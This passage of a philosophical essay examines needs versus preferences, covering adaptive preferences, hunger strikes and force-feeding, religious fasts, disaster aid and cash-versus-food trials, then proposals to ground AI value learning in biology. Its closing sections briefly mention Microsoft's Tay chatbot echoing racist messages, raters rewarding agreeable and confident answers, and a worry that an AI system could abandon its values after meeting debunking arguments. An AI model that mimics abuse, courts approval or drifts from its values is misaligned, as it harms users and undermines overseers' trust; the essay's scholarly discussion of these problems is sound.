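In *Needs in Political Theory*, Boss goes further and argues that Nussbaum, Sen, and Doyal and Gough all mistakenly look for a foundation for needs outside politics. This argument is more convincing for property rights than for food. Who should pay for food is a political question, but an adult who eats too little will lose weight however it is settled. Nussbaum's two methods also lead to the same conclusion about food and shelter, so the dispute matters much less for a biological floor than for the rest of her list.

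### Can deprivation change what people want?

An adaptive preference is one that deprivation has shaped, so that a person no longer wants what they cannot get. Sen writes that the downtrodden "lack the courage to desire things" that luckier people desire with confidence. He accepts that desires are some evidence of what people value, but thinks they are a poor basis for comparing the rich with the poor.

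Sen's best-known example comes from a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In it, 48.5% of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of the widows. Sen thought it very unlikely that the widows were really so much healthier. He later pointed out that people in Kerala, the Indian state with the highest life expectancy, reported far more illness than people in Bihar, where lives were shorter.

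These figures are a good reason not to measure health by asking people how they feel, but they are weaker evidence about preferences. A widow who thought her pains were normal might still have been glad to lose them. People in Kerala were also older on average and saw doctors more often, so they may have had more chronic illness and known more about it.

In a dry part of Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum met women who had been malnourished and without reliable clean water, but who had not complained about either until a government programme encouraged them to discuss their situation. They then began to demand improvements. They may have stopped hoping for anything better, but they may also not have known that their condition was unusual, much as people who sleep too little underestimate their impairment. Information can correct ignorance quickly, while a person who has given up hope may need to see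 a real alternative first.

### Telling adaptation from disagreement

The idea of adaptive preferences can also give experts an excuse not to listen to people. If a woman says she wants more food, the expert takes this as confirmation, and if she says she has enough, the expert concludes that deprivation has distorted her judgement, so no answer could count against the theory. Many Bangladeshi households that kept using wells with arsenic said the safe wells were too far away, a reason an outsider could have missed by assuming they were resigned to the arsenic.

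Everyone also adapts to some extent. A man who gives up hope of playing professional football and comes to prefer coaching has adjusted his desires to his prospects, and he is probably better off for it. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster tried to separate harmless adaptation from the troubling kind by how the preference formed. He contrasted deliberately changing one's desires with having them change unnoticed, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. But many harmless tastes form without anyone noticing, and a person can deliberately learn to accept an injustice.

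The philosopher Serene Khader proposed a different test in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). She treats a preference as inappropriately adaptive if:

1. it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing;
2. it formed in conditions that do not support flourishing; and
3. the person would probably change it after examining it and living in better conditions.

Suppose a village woman eats last and least because she believes that women need little food. She seems to meet all three conditions: she is anaemic, she grew up in a household that was often short of food, and she might well eat more if there were enough for everyone and a nurse explained the problem. A nun who keeps a strict but safe fast does not meet the first condition, and if she still fasts after years with good meals available, she probably does not meet the third. A mother may eat little so that her children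 can eat more. She would eat more in better circumstances, but there may be nothing wrong with her preferences even now, because she is choosing the best of bad options. Khader warns against mistaking such a trade-off for a distorted preference.

The third condition does most to protect people from an overconfident expert, because it depends on a prediction that could turn out to be false. But nobody can test the prediction without first improving the person's conditions, and until then it is a guess. Khader therefore treats a suspected adaptive preference as a reason to talk with the person, not as an automatic justification for overriding them.

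Physiological evidence can help with the first condition. A blood test can show that the woman who eats last is short of iron, whatever she says about her meals. That result would make it reasonable to offer her more food and ask again. If she has enough food, understands the risk and still eats little, the blood test does not show that her preference is mistaken.

### What needs theorists had already allowed

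Needs theorists object that Sen caricatured the basic-needs approach, which influenced development policy in the 1970s. He criticized it for focusing on supplying commodities, setting only a minimal standard, and treating poor people as passive recipients. Reader (2006), in *Does a Basic Needs Approach Require Capabilities?*, argues that the approach can answer every criticism capability theorists have made, and that they displaced it too hastily.

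She has a good case about choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a policy can provide a way to meet a need and leave people to decide whether to use it. A village clinic, for example, does not force anyone to see the doctor. *Conceptualising Capabilities and Dimensions of Advantage as Needs* (Fardell, 2020) quotes Paul Streeten, a leading advocate of the basic-needs approach, who wrote in 1979 that its objective was to "provide opportunities". People can need to do things as well as to have them, and according to Fardell they can also need the freedom to do them.

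Fardell also admits that in practice the programmes mostly focused on material goods, so Sen's criticism applies better to the policies than to the theory. Sen first presented basic capabilities as an interpretation of needs. Frances Stewart, another defender of the basic-needs approach, thinks the two approaches lead to very similar recommendations for reducing poverty.

Capability language still makes explicit that an opportunity can matter even to someone who never takes it up, which does not follow from the concept of a need. But it does not separate the urgent from the trivial, since the option to buy a sports car is also a capability. Robeyns makes the same complaint about preferences, which on their own do not distinguish a minimal amount of water from wine and a jacuzzi. A biological floor can use needs to determine what goes on the list and capabilities to determine the form in which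 to provide it.

### Polluted wells and shared air

Opportunity is a less helpful measure when no sensible person would want the alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that a village that has just received clean drinking water has no reason to leave its old polluted well open so that people can choose between clean and dirty water. Sen can answer this objection because he judges freedom by the quality of the options as well as their number. When a government eradicates malaria from a region, people there lose the option of living with malaria, but he counts the change as a gain in capability.

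The well example is sound only if the new supply replaces every use of the old one, and for many families in Barisal it did not. A well that is unsafe to drink from may still be useful for washing clothes. Before closing it, someone would have to ask the villagers what else they used it for.

People have even less choice about outdoor air. The World Health Organization's guideline for fine particles is an annual average of 5 micrograms per cubic metre, and nearly everyone breathes air that exceeds it. A rich family can buy a purifier for the bedroom or move to the coast, but a street trader in Delhi has to breathe the air in the street. For the trader, having the opportunity to breathe clean air is the same as breathing it, so it makes sense to measure exposure directly. Nussbaum accepts that governments should regulate contaminants rather than leave the matter to individual choice, partly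 because investigating every hazard would be a great burden for each citizen.

Direct measurement does not settle how clean the air should be. An access floor for food lets one person feast while another fasts, but everyone in a neighbourhood has to share the same air, including those who would accept more smoke in exchange for cheaper heating. Facts about lungs make it safe to presume that all of them would prefer cleaner air if they had to give up nothing for it. Somebody would still have to ask them how much heating they would give up, and then find a way to decide between the family that wants to burn coal in January and the neighbour who has asthma.

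## Fasting, hunger strikes, food aid and the objection from paternalism

The street trader in Delhi has to breathe the air in the street, but people can refuse most other things that affect their bodies. Some refuse food knowing exactly what will happen to them. Whether a biological floor justifies intervening depends on the intervention, which could range from opening a soup kitchen to force-feeding a prisoner through a tube.

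### Four uses of a floor

People can use a floor in four main ways, from the least to the most intrusive:

1. *Making something available.* A charity opens a free kitchen, and people come if they like.
2. *Supplying it by default.* A hospital brings every patient lunch, and anyone who doesn't want it sends the tray back.
3. *Forbidding its opposite.* A government bans lead paint or seals a poisoned well.
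4. *Forcing it on someone.* Prison doctors feed a man who refuses to eat.

The seriousness of the objection from paternalism depends on what happens to the people whose preferences the floor gets wrong. Suppose 98 people in a hundred want to eat enough and two do not. If a kitchen opens, the two can stay at home and lose nothing. If lunch arrives by default, they have the small nuisance of turning it down. A ban on fasting would stop them from doing something they want to do, and force-feeding would override their refusal completely.

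Using the floor to justify force also has a problem that its other uses don't. The 98 would have eaten anyway, so force is needed only for the two who refuse. The floor's accuracy about nearly everyone doesn't justify forcing these two, because their refusal shows that it failed to predict what they want.

The order is only approximate. Banning lead paint overrides few preferences because hardly anyone misses it, while a default that people cannot refuse is close to force. If a town adds fluoride to its only water supply, residents who object have to buy bottled water.

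### Refusing food while needing it

A hunger striker still needs to eat. McLeod, Shaw and Tanyi (2025) call this need absolute in *Needs, harms, and liberalism* because a person has no power to relinquish it.

Suppose a prisoner is fasting to get a retrial. She might rank the possible outcomes like this:

1. eating, with a retrial
2. fasting, with some chance of a retrial
3. eating, with no retrial

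The hunger striker would rather eat than fast if it made no difference to her case, as her biology suggests. But she must choose between fasting with some chance of a retrial and eating with none, and her body doesn't show which of those she prefers. As she loses weight, her doctors become more certain that she needs food, but they learn nothing about whether she wants to end the strike.

### What the Declaration of Malta requires of doctors

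The best-known ethical guidance on hunger strikes is the World Medical Association's *Declaration of Malta on Hunger Strikers* (1991, revised 2017). It recognises that strikers rarely wish to die, although some are prepared to.

Much of the guidance is about finding out what the striker wants. Doctors must check that the striker is mentally capable of making the decision. They must explain in plain language the likely damage and how extra fluids and thiamine can delay it, then ask what the striker has understood. These conversations must be private, and any interpreter must have no connection to the prison, because guards, relatives or other prisoners may be pressuring the striker. Doctors must ask strikers every day whether they wish to continue and what should happen once they can no longer communicate. A doctor who cannot in good conscience accept a refusal must say so at the outset and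 refer the striker to a doctor who can.

Starvation eventually makes people confused, so doctors may have to rely on instructions the striker gave earlier. If the striker's refusal of feeding was voluntary and informed, doctors should generally respect it after the striker can no longer repeat it. The refusal may lapse if circumstances have changed radically, for instance if the government has granted the retrial the striker demanded. In rare cases, doctors may also override instructions they believe the striker gave under duress. If there are no instructions and no other record of the striker's wishes, doctors must act in the striker's best interests, which include personal values as well as health, and they may decide to feed. If the striker recovers and still insists on fasting, doctors should respect that decision.

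The World Medical Association says that feeding a competent person by force is "never ethically acceptable". Its *Declaration of Tokyo*, which covers the treatment of prisoners more generally, adds that at least one other independent doctor should confirm that the prisoner is competent.

The World Medical Association used to give doctors more discretion. Its *Declaration on Hunger Strikers* (1991) described a conflict between the sanctity of life and the patient's autonomy, and let doctors decide for a striker who had become confused or fallen into a coma. The difference would have mattered in the 1981 hunger strike at the Maze prison near Belfast. Ten Irish republican prisoners starved to death, and the British government did not force-feed them. Several other strikers survived because their families asked doctors to intervene once they had lost consciousness. Under the present guidance,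 the men's own instructions would normally have come first. The survivors did not resume their fasts, perhaps because they were glad to be alive or because they knew their families would step in again.

### Why states have force-fed prisoners

Governments that force-feed prisoners usually argue that they have a duty to keep them alive. *The Role of Doctors in Hunger Strikes* (2017) contrasts the Declaration of Malta with the position of the European Court of Human Rights, which has ruled that lifesaving force-feeding is compatible with this duty. The court does set conditions. In 2005 it held that Ukraine had tortured a prisoner, Yevgen Nevmerzhitsky, by using handcuffs, a mouth-widener and a rubber tube to force-feed him without showing that this was medically necessary.

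McLeod and colleagues observe that people who put a jaguar in a zoo take on a duty to feed it, because it can no longer hunt. A state that locks someone up takes on a similar duty, but it can fulfil that duty by bringing meals to the cell. Unlike a jaguar, a prisoner can have reasons for refusing the food. Force-feeding can also injure the person it is supposed to save. In Turkey, some hunger strikers suffered brain damage after doctors force-fed them without giving them thiamine.

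Another argument for force-feeding is that a prisoner may be refusing food only because an organisation has ordered its members to fast and punishes those who eat. This argument is at least based on the prisoner's own preferences, and the World Medical Association shares the concern. That risk is a good reason to talk to each striker alone, but not to force-feed all of them.

Governments also worry that a death will set off riots, or that they will have to give in to the strikers' demands. In 2015 Israel passed a law that lets a court authorise force-feeding and consider security when deciding. The country's medical association told doctors not to take part. Force-feeding a prisoner to preserve public order isn't paternalistic, because it is meant to benefit other people. The justification depends on evidence about riots, so the prisoner's need for food doesn't support it.

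### Religious fasts and their exemptions

Some communities that fast have made their own exceptions for people whose health is at risk. During Ramadan, healthy adult Muslims go without food and drink from dawn to sunset. The Quran exempts people who are ill or travelling and lets them make up the days later. Many scholars extend the exemption to pregnant women who fear for their own health or the baby's.

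Jewish law has a similar exemption for the fast of Yom Kippur. Under the Talmud's rule, if a patient and a doctor disagree about whether the patient needs food, the patient eats. This applies even when the patient is the one who denies needing food, because illness may have clouded the patient's judgement. The rule makes sense because missing a necessary meal could kill the patient, which is worse than breaking the fast unnecessarily.

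In the second case the Talmud's rule is to follow the doctor over the patient, which the Declaration of Malta forbids if the patient is competent. The difference is smaller than it looks because an observant Jew normally accepts that preserving life comes before the fast. The doctor is therefore correcting a mistake about the patient's body. A hunger striker and a prison doctor, however, can agree completely about the striker's body and still disagree about whether the protest is worth the damage.

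Many people do not use the exemptions. Ibrahim Salti and colleagues surveyed more than 12,000 Muslims with diabetes in 13 countries and reported in 2004 that 43% of those with type 1 diabetes and 79% of those with type 2 had fasted for at least 15 days of Ramadan. Dangerously low blood sugar was more common during the fast than in the rest of the year. Like the religious man in Sen's example, all of these people could have eaten. Some probably underestimated the risk, while others may have understood it and wanted to share the fast with their families. A doctor can explain the risk to those who underestimated it and help the others adjust their medication.

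### Disasters in which nobody can be asked

After an earthquake, aid workers have to order food and tents for thousands of people before they can ask any of them what they want. This is like the case of the stranger in the snow, but with more people, and aid workers who guess wrong can usually change the next delivery.

In 1994, cholera and other diseases killed tens of thousands of Rwandan refugees around Goma, in what was then Zaire. *Standards*, a history of how aid agencies responded, describes their attempt to decide what it takes to survive a catastrophe. They had to settle how many calories and litres of water a person needs, but also whether people need mobile phones, condoms or cigarettes. In 1997 a group of charities and the Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement started the Sphere Project to write common minimum standards. The current handbook, published by Sphere (2018), includes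 these figures:

- *Food:* 2,100 kcal per person per day, with at least a tenth of the energy from protein.
- *Water:* 15 litres per person per day for drinking, cooking and washing, of which people drink about 3.
- *Shelter:* 3.5 square metres of living space per person, and more in cold places where people have to cook and wash indoors.

Sphere's handbooks distinguish standards from the indicators that show whether an agency has met them. Shelter Projects, which collects case studies of emergency housing, complains that people often quote 3.5 square metres per person as the standard, although it is only an indicator with guidance notes. The shelter chapter of an earlier edition came out of broad consultation and consensus. Physiologists can estimate how much water a person must drink, but no comparable measurement shows that 3.5 square metres is enough and 3 is not. The figure can be hard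 to meet where people had less space than that before the disaster.

The food figure is an average for a typical population of adults and children doing light activity. Planners adjust it to the circumstances. Under UN guidance, they add about 100 kcal for every 5 degrees that the average temperature falls below 20°C, so a camp at 10°C would need about 2,300 kcal per person. An average is a poor test of whether a particular person is hungry, but it is a sensible basis for ordering food. A family that receives four average rations can give more to a teenage son and less to his small sister.

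Sphere presents its standards as reflecting human rights to water, food, housing and health, so it does not rely on a claim about preferences. Aid agencies could reasonably assume that recipients want food, but not that they prefer rice to maize. Once the roads are open and the shops have food, agencies can give recipients money and let them choose.

### Giving food or giving money

Economists have tested whether people who receive money eat worse than people who receive food. *Testing Paternalism* (Cunha, 2014) examines this using a food programme in rural Mexico. The government randomly assigned about 200 poor villages to receive cash, a monthly box of food, or nothing during the study. The box contained ten items, including beans, rice and powdered milk.

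A box of food changes what a family eats only if it contains more of something than the family would have bought. Suppose a family normally buys 5 kg of beans a month and receives 2 kg. It can buy only 3 kg and spend the savings on something else, so the beans are as good as cash. If the family never buys powdered milk, the milk does change its diet, unless the family sells it or gives it away. Economists call the beans infra-marginal and the milk extra-marginal.

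Mexican families would have spent at least as much on food as the boxes were worth anyway, but the boxes held more of some items than families would have bought, so they did change which foods people ate. Women and children who received food had slightly different nutrient intakes from those who received cash, but Cunha found no meaningful difference in their health. The comparison somewhat favoured food, because the box was worth about a third more than the cash at local shop prices. So there was little evidence that the government knew better than the families what they should eat.

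Hidrobo, Hoddinott and colleagues (2014), in *Cash, food, or vouchers*, made a more even comparison in seven towns in northern Ecuador. The World Food Programme, the UN's food aid agency, was helping Colombian refugees and poor Ecuadorians there. The researchers randomly assigned neighbourhoods to a control group or to six monthly transfers worth $40 per household, and groups of households within the treated neighbourhoods received one of the following:

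- *food:* 24 kg of rice, 8 kg of lentils, 4 litres of oil and 8 cans of sardines
- *vouchers* for approved foods at local supermarkets
- *cash* on a bank card

Everyone who received a transfer also had to attend nutrition classes. The analysis covered 2,087 households.

| | Food | Vouchers | Cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in calories | 21% | 18% | 12% |
| Increase in calories, households at or below 2,100 kcal | 28% | 19% | 12% |
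| Change in share of households with poor or borderline diets | −5 points | −4 points | −2 points |
| Recipients who wanted all future aid in the same form | 55% | 56% | 77% |
| Recipients who wanted none of it in the same form | 28% | 31% | 9% |
| Delivery cost per transfer | $11.46 | $3.27 | $2.99 |

On average, cash recipients spent 83% of the money on food, and they ate more calories and a wider variety of foods than the control group. Cash did not push people below a nutritional floor, but it was less effective than food at helping people whose intake was already low. A household that started at 1,700 kcal per adult would reach about 2,180 with the average gain from food, but only 1,900 with the average gain from cash. The fall in poor diets among cash recipients was also too small to be statistically reliable.

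This matters less if 2,100 kcal is too high a floor. It is the recommended intake for a moderately active young woman, not the threshold for harm. The study didn't measure health. Cash recipients may have had enough calories and wanted better food, like the subsidised households in China. They ate meat and dairy more often than the control group.

Stated preferences favour cash, though people may tend to endorse whatever they already receive. Hidrobo and colleagues therefore find it more interesting that only 9% of cash recipients wanted none of their future aid in cash, while 28% of food recipients wanted none of it in food. Cash was also more convenient. Recipients spent 45 minutes travelling and waiting for it, compared with about an hour and a half for food, and some food recipients had to take a taxi home with their rice. Even so, over half of food recipients wanted to keep receiving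 only food, so giving everyone cash because most people like it would overrule them too.

These results come from places with working markets. Cash is no use if an earthquake has closed the shops, and if food prices double, $40 buys half as much food, while a sack of rice still feeds as many people as before. Where markets work, agencies can use the floor to set the amount of cash they give and let people decide what to do with it.

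### Griffin's scholars and their library

In 1986 James Griffin argued that needs should not automatically come before wants. His example was a group of scholars who prefer a library extension to exercise equipment. He thought it would be odd to insist on giving them the equipment when they value it less. Their own wellbeing is at stake, so they should decide how much their health matters compared with their work.

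Needs theorists can accept most of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that officials don't have to decide what people need without involving them, and that Braybrooke, Doyal and Gough all give those people a part in the decision. Needs can also have some special weight without outweighing everything else. A library could matter more than a mild risk to the scholars' fitness, even if it would not matter more than a serious risk to their lives.

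The example also makes Griffin's case easier because exercise equipment is only a satisfier. The scholars need exercise, which they could get by walking to the library. David Wiggins gives special moral importance only to needs that a person cannot escape or easily meet in another way, and that cause serious harm if unmet. It would be much harder to believe that all the scholars preferred books to clean drinking water.

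They might not all agree, either. Suppose one of them has a heart condition and can exercise safely only on the equipment. The majority may give up their own exercise for the library, but their vote would also take away hers. Griffin's argument that people should judge their own wellbeing then supports her objection.

T. M. Scanlon had suggested another reply in 1975. A man might be willing to go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god, but it doesn't follow that other people have as strong a reason to help him build it as to help him eat. This seems right, and it separates two questions that the scholars' example combines. People can be free to sacrifice their own needs for a project without being entitled to have others pay for it. If a donor offers the scholars money because they are unhealthy, the amount can depend on their needs, and there is still a good case for letting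 them spend it on books. But the donor does no wrong by refusing to fund a library for scholars who are already healthy.

### Needs and harm to other people

McLeod and colleagues argue that people's needs can help to limit interference, although liberals often distrust claims about needs because they seem to invite it. They start from John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which holds that society may use power over people against their will only to prevent harm to others. They reject the word "only", since liberals also accept taxes for public goods, but they agree that preventing harm to others can justify coercion. Harm is difficult to define, however, and if it includes being offended, the principle could justify banning almost any opinion.

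Their solution is to define harm in terms of needs. One person harms another by:

- causing or prolonging bodily damage that takes away or reduces the other's ability to meet their needs; or
- causing or prolonging surroundings that interfere with that ability, or with a person's capacity to judge what is just and to form their own idea of a good life.

Harm, unlike offence, does not depend on the attitudes of the person affected. If a factory poisons a Bangladeshi family's drinking water with arsenic, the family is harmed even if they have never heard of arsenic. A devout man who reads a blasphemous novel may be furious, but he can still eat, sleep and think about justice.

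This is a liberal reason to give needs special weight, because an official can recognise the harm without deciding whose idea of a good life is correct. The second part of the definition may still be too broad. A new supermarket that puts a grocer out of business makes it harder for him to feed his family, but few liberals would call that a harm the state has reason to prevent. McLeod and colleagues could answer that a reason for coercion can be outweighed, but then protecting liberty would depend largely on how the reasons are weighed.

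The argument also concerns harm to others, so it does not support forcing people to look after themselves. It can justify stopping a factory from poisoning a well or a prison from withholding food, but not force-feeding a prisoner who has chosen to fast. It does not establish a duty to provide what a person lacks, because on this account failing to help someone meet a need does not in itself harm them.

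It does apply to the family that wants to burn coal in January. If their smoke damages the lungs of the neighbour with asthma, they harm her whether or not she knows where the smoke comes from, and that is a reason to restrict the coal. But the family needs to keep warm, and a ban that left them without heating would harm them too.

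## Proposals to ground AI value learning in the human body

Like doctors and aid workers, designers of AI systems can go by what people say and do, or they can start from some idea of what people need. Most current methods take the first approach. A few researchers think biology could supply what these methods miss, though they disagree about which part of biology to use.

### Learning from ratings and behaviour

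In reward learning, an AI system estimates what people want from their behaviour, ratings or statements. In one widely used method, people pick the better of two answers from the system. A second program learns to predict their picks, and developers train the system to produce answers that this program scores highly. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) mentions a system that learned to do a backflip from about a thousand such comparisons. In another method, inverse reinforcement learning, the system observes what people do and works out which goals would explain it.

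Both methods usually assume that people choose better options more often than worse ones, but not every time. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give the standard formula, in which ∝ means "is proportional to":

probability of choosing an option ∝ *e*^(β × value)

The value is how good the person expects the option to be, and β measures how reliably they choose the best one. If β is zero, they choose at random.

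Suppose a family fetches water from a nearby well 88% of the time and from a distant one 12% of the time. If β is 1, the nearby well must be worth 2 units more to them, because *e*² / (*e*² + 1) = 0.88. But they would make the same choices if β were −1 and the distant well were worth 2 units more, which would mean they tend to pick what they like least. This is absurd, but observing more of their choices cannot rule it out, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that favouring simpler explanations does not either. So an AI system needs some assumption about people before it can learn their preferences from their behaviour. Even with a sensible assumption, it would learn nothing about the family's informed preference if the nearby well contained arsenic and they did not know.

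Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, point out that people tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, and that raters who cannot judge an answer go by its length, fluency and confidence. Some people, such as infants and patients in a coma, cannot rate anything.

### Goals that people cannot report

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued in 2022 that AI researchers pay too much attention to the preferences people can express and too little to the rest of the body. He thinks the body has goals in the same sense as a thermostat, which acts to keep a room within a certain temperature range but feels nothing. The body keeps its temperature, blood sugar and many other variables within narrow limits, a process called homeostasis. People are unaware of most of this activity, including the body's daily defences against cancer. Since nobody can report such goals, Miller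 concludes that AI systems would have to learn them from biology and medicine, perhaps with the help of sensors on the body.

Miller is most interested in cases where a person's stated wishes seem to conflict with their body's signals. In one example, a girl with anorexia says she should not eat today, while her heart rhythm is becoming dangerous. Miller suggests that an AI assistant should perhaps give weight to her body's signals as well as her words. But he thinks an AI system might rightly honour a dying patient's written refusal of treatment, even though the patient's organs are still working to sustain life.

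Miller is right that people are unaware of much of what keeps them alive. But a preference is a ranking, and organs such as the liver don't rank options. Most of the goals he describes are needs, and calling them preferences assumes that people want whatever they need. Some are not even needs. If Felipe, the man in Fletcher's example who needs a transplant, receives one, his immune system will attack it as foreign, and he will have to take drugs to suppress the attack. By Miller's reasoning, his body would prefer to destroy the organ he needs and wants.

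In another of Miller's examples, which body parts matter most depends on the person's plans. If a crash is unavoidable, he would want his self-driving car to protect his eyes and hands, because he reads and types for a living, while a dancer might care more about her knees. The car's designers can use anatomy to predict what a given impact would do to a knee, but they would have to ask the passenger how much the knee matters to her.

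### Emotions shared with other mammals

*Mammalian Value Systems* (Sarma and Hay, 2016) starts from emotions instead of organs. It divides human values into those we share with other mammals, those added by human intelligence, and those added by several thousand years of culture. For the mammalian values, it relies on the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, who described seven emotional systems in the older regions of the brain: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play.

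An AI system would start with these as rough assumptions and correct them by observing people. Sarma and Hay give the example of a household robot that notices that the family cat is nutritious and cooks it, because nobody has told it how the family feels about the cat. A robot that started out expecting people to be attached to their pets would be less likely to make this mistake.

With better starting assumptions, the system also needs fewer observations. Suppose the robot wants to be 99% sure that the family is attached to the cat, and that each observation, such as someone stroking the cat, is twice as likely if they are. If it starts at even odds, it needs seven observations, since the odds have to reach 99 to 1 and 2⁷ is 128. If it starts at 9 to 1 in favour, it needs only four. If it starts at 9 to 1 against, it needs ten, so a wrong assumption about human nature can require more observations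 than no assumption.

In a later paper, *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety*, Sarma, Safron and Hay (2018) call unreliable findings in biology and psychology a key obstacle, and say that the most immediate next step is to repeat the studies their proposal would depend on.

Panksepp's seven emotional systems do not include thirst or the urge to breathe. He treated hunger and thirst as a separate class of feelings. The seven systems are an awkward starting point for a biological baseline of human preferences, because care, play and rage take very different forms across cultures, while everyone who is short of water needs to drink.

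Sarma and Hay expect that many of these cultural differences will prove superficial. In their example, two friends argue over whether to eat Indian or Italian food. One wants something spicy and the other wants noodles, so a Thai restaurant would suit both. This repeats the distinction between needs and satisfiers and has the same weakness, since some people want a particular thing.

### Human values as evolved preferences

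In *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, Roger Dearnaley proposes defining human values as the preferences about outcomes that humans evolved to have. He offers this definition as a replacement for Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI system work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Dearnaley objects that nobody knows whether this process would arrive at a single answer, and argues that evolutionary psychology at least makes testable claims. He admits that many of its present claims are little more than plausible stories, and expects AI systems to do much of the research needed to improve them.

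Dearnaley thinks our evolved moral intuitions produce only a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of outcomes and leaves others unranked. For example, nearly everyone ranks human extinction below both a society that puts individual freedom first and one that puts cohesion first, but evolution does not settle which society is better. An AI system could therefore score the freedom-first society, the cohesion-first society and extinction 2, 1 and 0, or 1, 2 and 0, and be compatible with human values either way, but scores of 0, 1 and 2 would be incompatible because they rank extinction highest.

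This feature of the proposal is sensible and suits a biological floor. A floor also ranks only some outcomes, since it puts having enough water above dying of thirst but doesn't rank tea against coffee.

Dearnaley's examples are less convincing than his definition. He lists a liking for flowers, parks, seashores and temperatures around 75°F (24°C) among our evolved values. But the room temperature that people find comfortable depends partly on the climate they live in, so an AI system that set every thermostat to 24°C would do worse than one that asked people what they preferred. The evolved part is more plausibly the body's regulation of its core temperature, which hardly differs between hot and cold climates.

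### Taste as a substitute for natural selection

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) gives the fullest account of how such preferences could have arisen. Natural selection works by killing organisms that make bad choices or leaving them without offspring. An animal does better if an internal mechanism rejects a bad choice before it does harm. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry that could have poisoned it. The psychologist Donald Campbell called such mechanisms vicarious selectors because they select in place of natural selection. Thirst, pain and fear are also vicarious selectors, as is the membrane of a cell, which lets nutrients in and keeps toxins out.

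These mechanisms can mislead, as when poisonous fruit tastes sweet. They also conflict with one another. A hungry person eats without restraint, then remembers an hour later that they wanted to lose weight. Heylighen argues that evolution never combined the mechanisms into one overall score, and that this is an advantage because each can restrain the others.

He thinks human values are too numerous, and too often unconscious, for anyone to write down, but he does not recommend building thirst and pain into AI systems. Language models learn these values anyway from the billions of documents that people have written. If a model has to complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is", it will choose a word like "wrong", because that is what people usually write.

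For bodily needs, this seems largely right. A language model can learn from textbooks that people need water and that arsenic is poisonous, without a theory of why we evolved to be thirsty. Somebody still has to test the water to find out whether a particular well is contaminated. For social values, the argument depends heavily on who wrote the text the model learns from. *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2018) describes Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter. People sent it racist and misogynistic messages, and Microsoft shut it down after it began to reply in kind.

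### Wants, needs and genes

A fact about evolution or the body could show what people want, what is good for them, or what helped their ancestors' genes spread. The proposals differ in which of these their evidence supports.

Without relying on evolution, Hou and Green (2023), in *Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment*, derive five values from what humanity must have in order to exist: survival (including food, shelter and health), continuation across generations, society, education and truth. Hou and Green argue that rejecting any of the five would lead to extinction and leave nobody to value anything.

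| Proposal | Starts from | What this mainly shows |
|---|---|---|
| Miller | How organs and cells regulate the body | What keeps a body working |
| Sarma and Hay | Emotions shared by mammals | What people are likely to want |
| Dearnaley | Preferences that humans evolved | What people are likely to want, and how it once served their genes |
| Heylighen | Internal substitutes for natural selection | What served our ancestors' genes |
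| Hou and Green | Conditions for human existence | What a population needs |

The distinctions hardly matter for someone dying of thirst, because drinking helped our ancestors survive and have children, is good for the person now, and is what the person wants. They matter more when people decide whether to have children. A gene that led people to have as many surviving children as possible would spread, but most people who can get contraception use it. Miller suggests that AI systems might serve the long-term interests of our genes, but leaves the question for another essay. Few people would want an assistant that tried to talk them out of contraception for the sake of their genes.

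Hou and Green avoid this problem by applying their values to groups, as Corning does with reproduction. But this means their argument cannot support a presumption about an individual. Humanity would survive if one unconscious stranger froze to death in the snow, so a rescuer needs another reason to think the stranger wants a blanket.

### Harmful tastes and tribal loyalties

Dearnaley himself asks whether an AI system should give people the sugar they evolved to like. A taste for sugar helped hunter-gatherers, but in a modern city it contributes to diabetes and heart disease, an example of evolutionary mismatch. He observes that societies generally let people do as they please when little is at stake, and turn to warning labels and social pressure as the danger grows. Better versions of appetite-reducing drugs such as Ozempic might remove the conflict between taste and health. Where there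 is no easy fix, he would have the AI system discuss with people what they would want if they knew more and thought faster. That is very close to Yudkowsky's proposal, so when an evolved taste conflicts with a person's health, Dearnaley ends up relying on the idea he set out to replace.

This objection applies much less to thirst, because water does the same for the body today as it did 100,000 years ago. Still, older people often feel too little thirst when they are short of water, and the urge to breathe can also fail, as in carbon monoxide poisoning. These failures are reasons to base a floor on how much water or oxygen a body needs instead of on what the person feels, but they do not suggest that anyone would rather go without.

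Humans probably also evolved to favour their own group, and a reader of Dearnaley's post objected that taking values from evolution would push AI systems towards tribalism. Dearnaley argues that people also evolved a sense of fairness towards members of their own society, and that trade has now made everyone part of one society. This is optimistic, since people have traded with their neighbours for thousands of years and gone to war with them anyway. In reply to another comment, he adds that his definition covers only what the great majority of people agree on. This answers the objection better, but it also considerably shortens the list of values.

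Tribal loyalty doesn't affect whether a person wants water, but it could affect whom they are willing to share it with. An AI system distributing water after an earthquake could use biology to estimate how much each family needed, but it would be a mistake to use our evolved loyalties to decide which families to serve first.

### Do evolutionary origins discredit a value?

Philosophers have asked whether learning where a value came from should make us doubt it. In Dale and Saad's example, you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone once gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have any reason to hold it. In an evolutionary debunking argument, natural selection plays the role of the pill. Selection gave us values that helped our ancestors reproduce, and it would have done so whether or not those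 values were correct.

Some of these arguments are local, targeting a particular value such as the wish to punish wrongdoers for its own sake, and others are global, targeting all moral values at once. Dale and Saad think the global ones are arguably the least plausible, but they worry that a capable AI system might come across one of these arguments, sound or not, and change its values.

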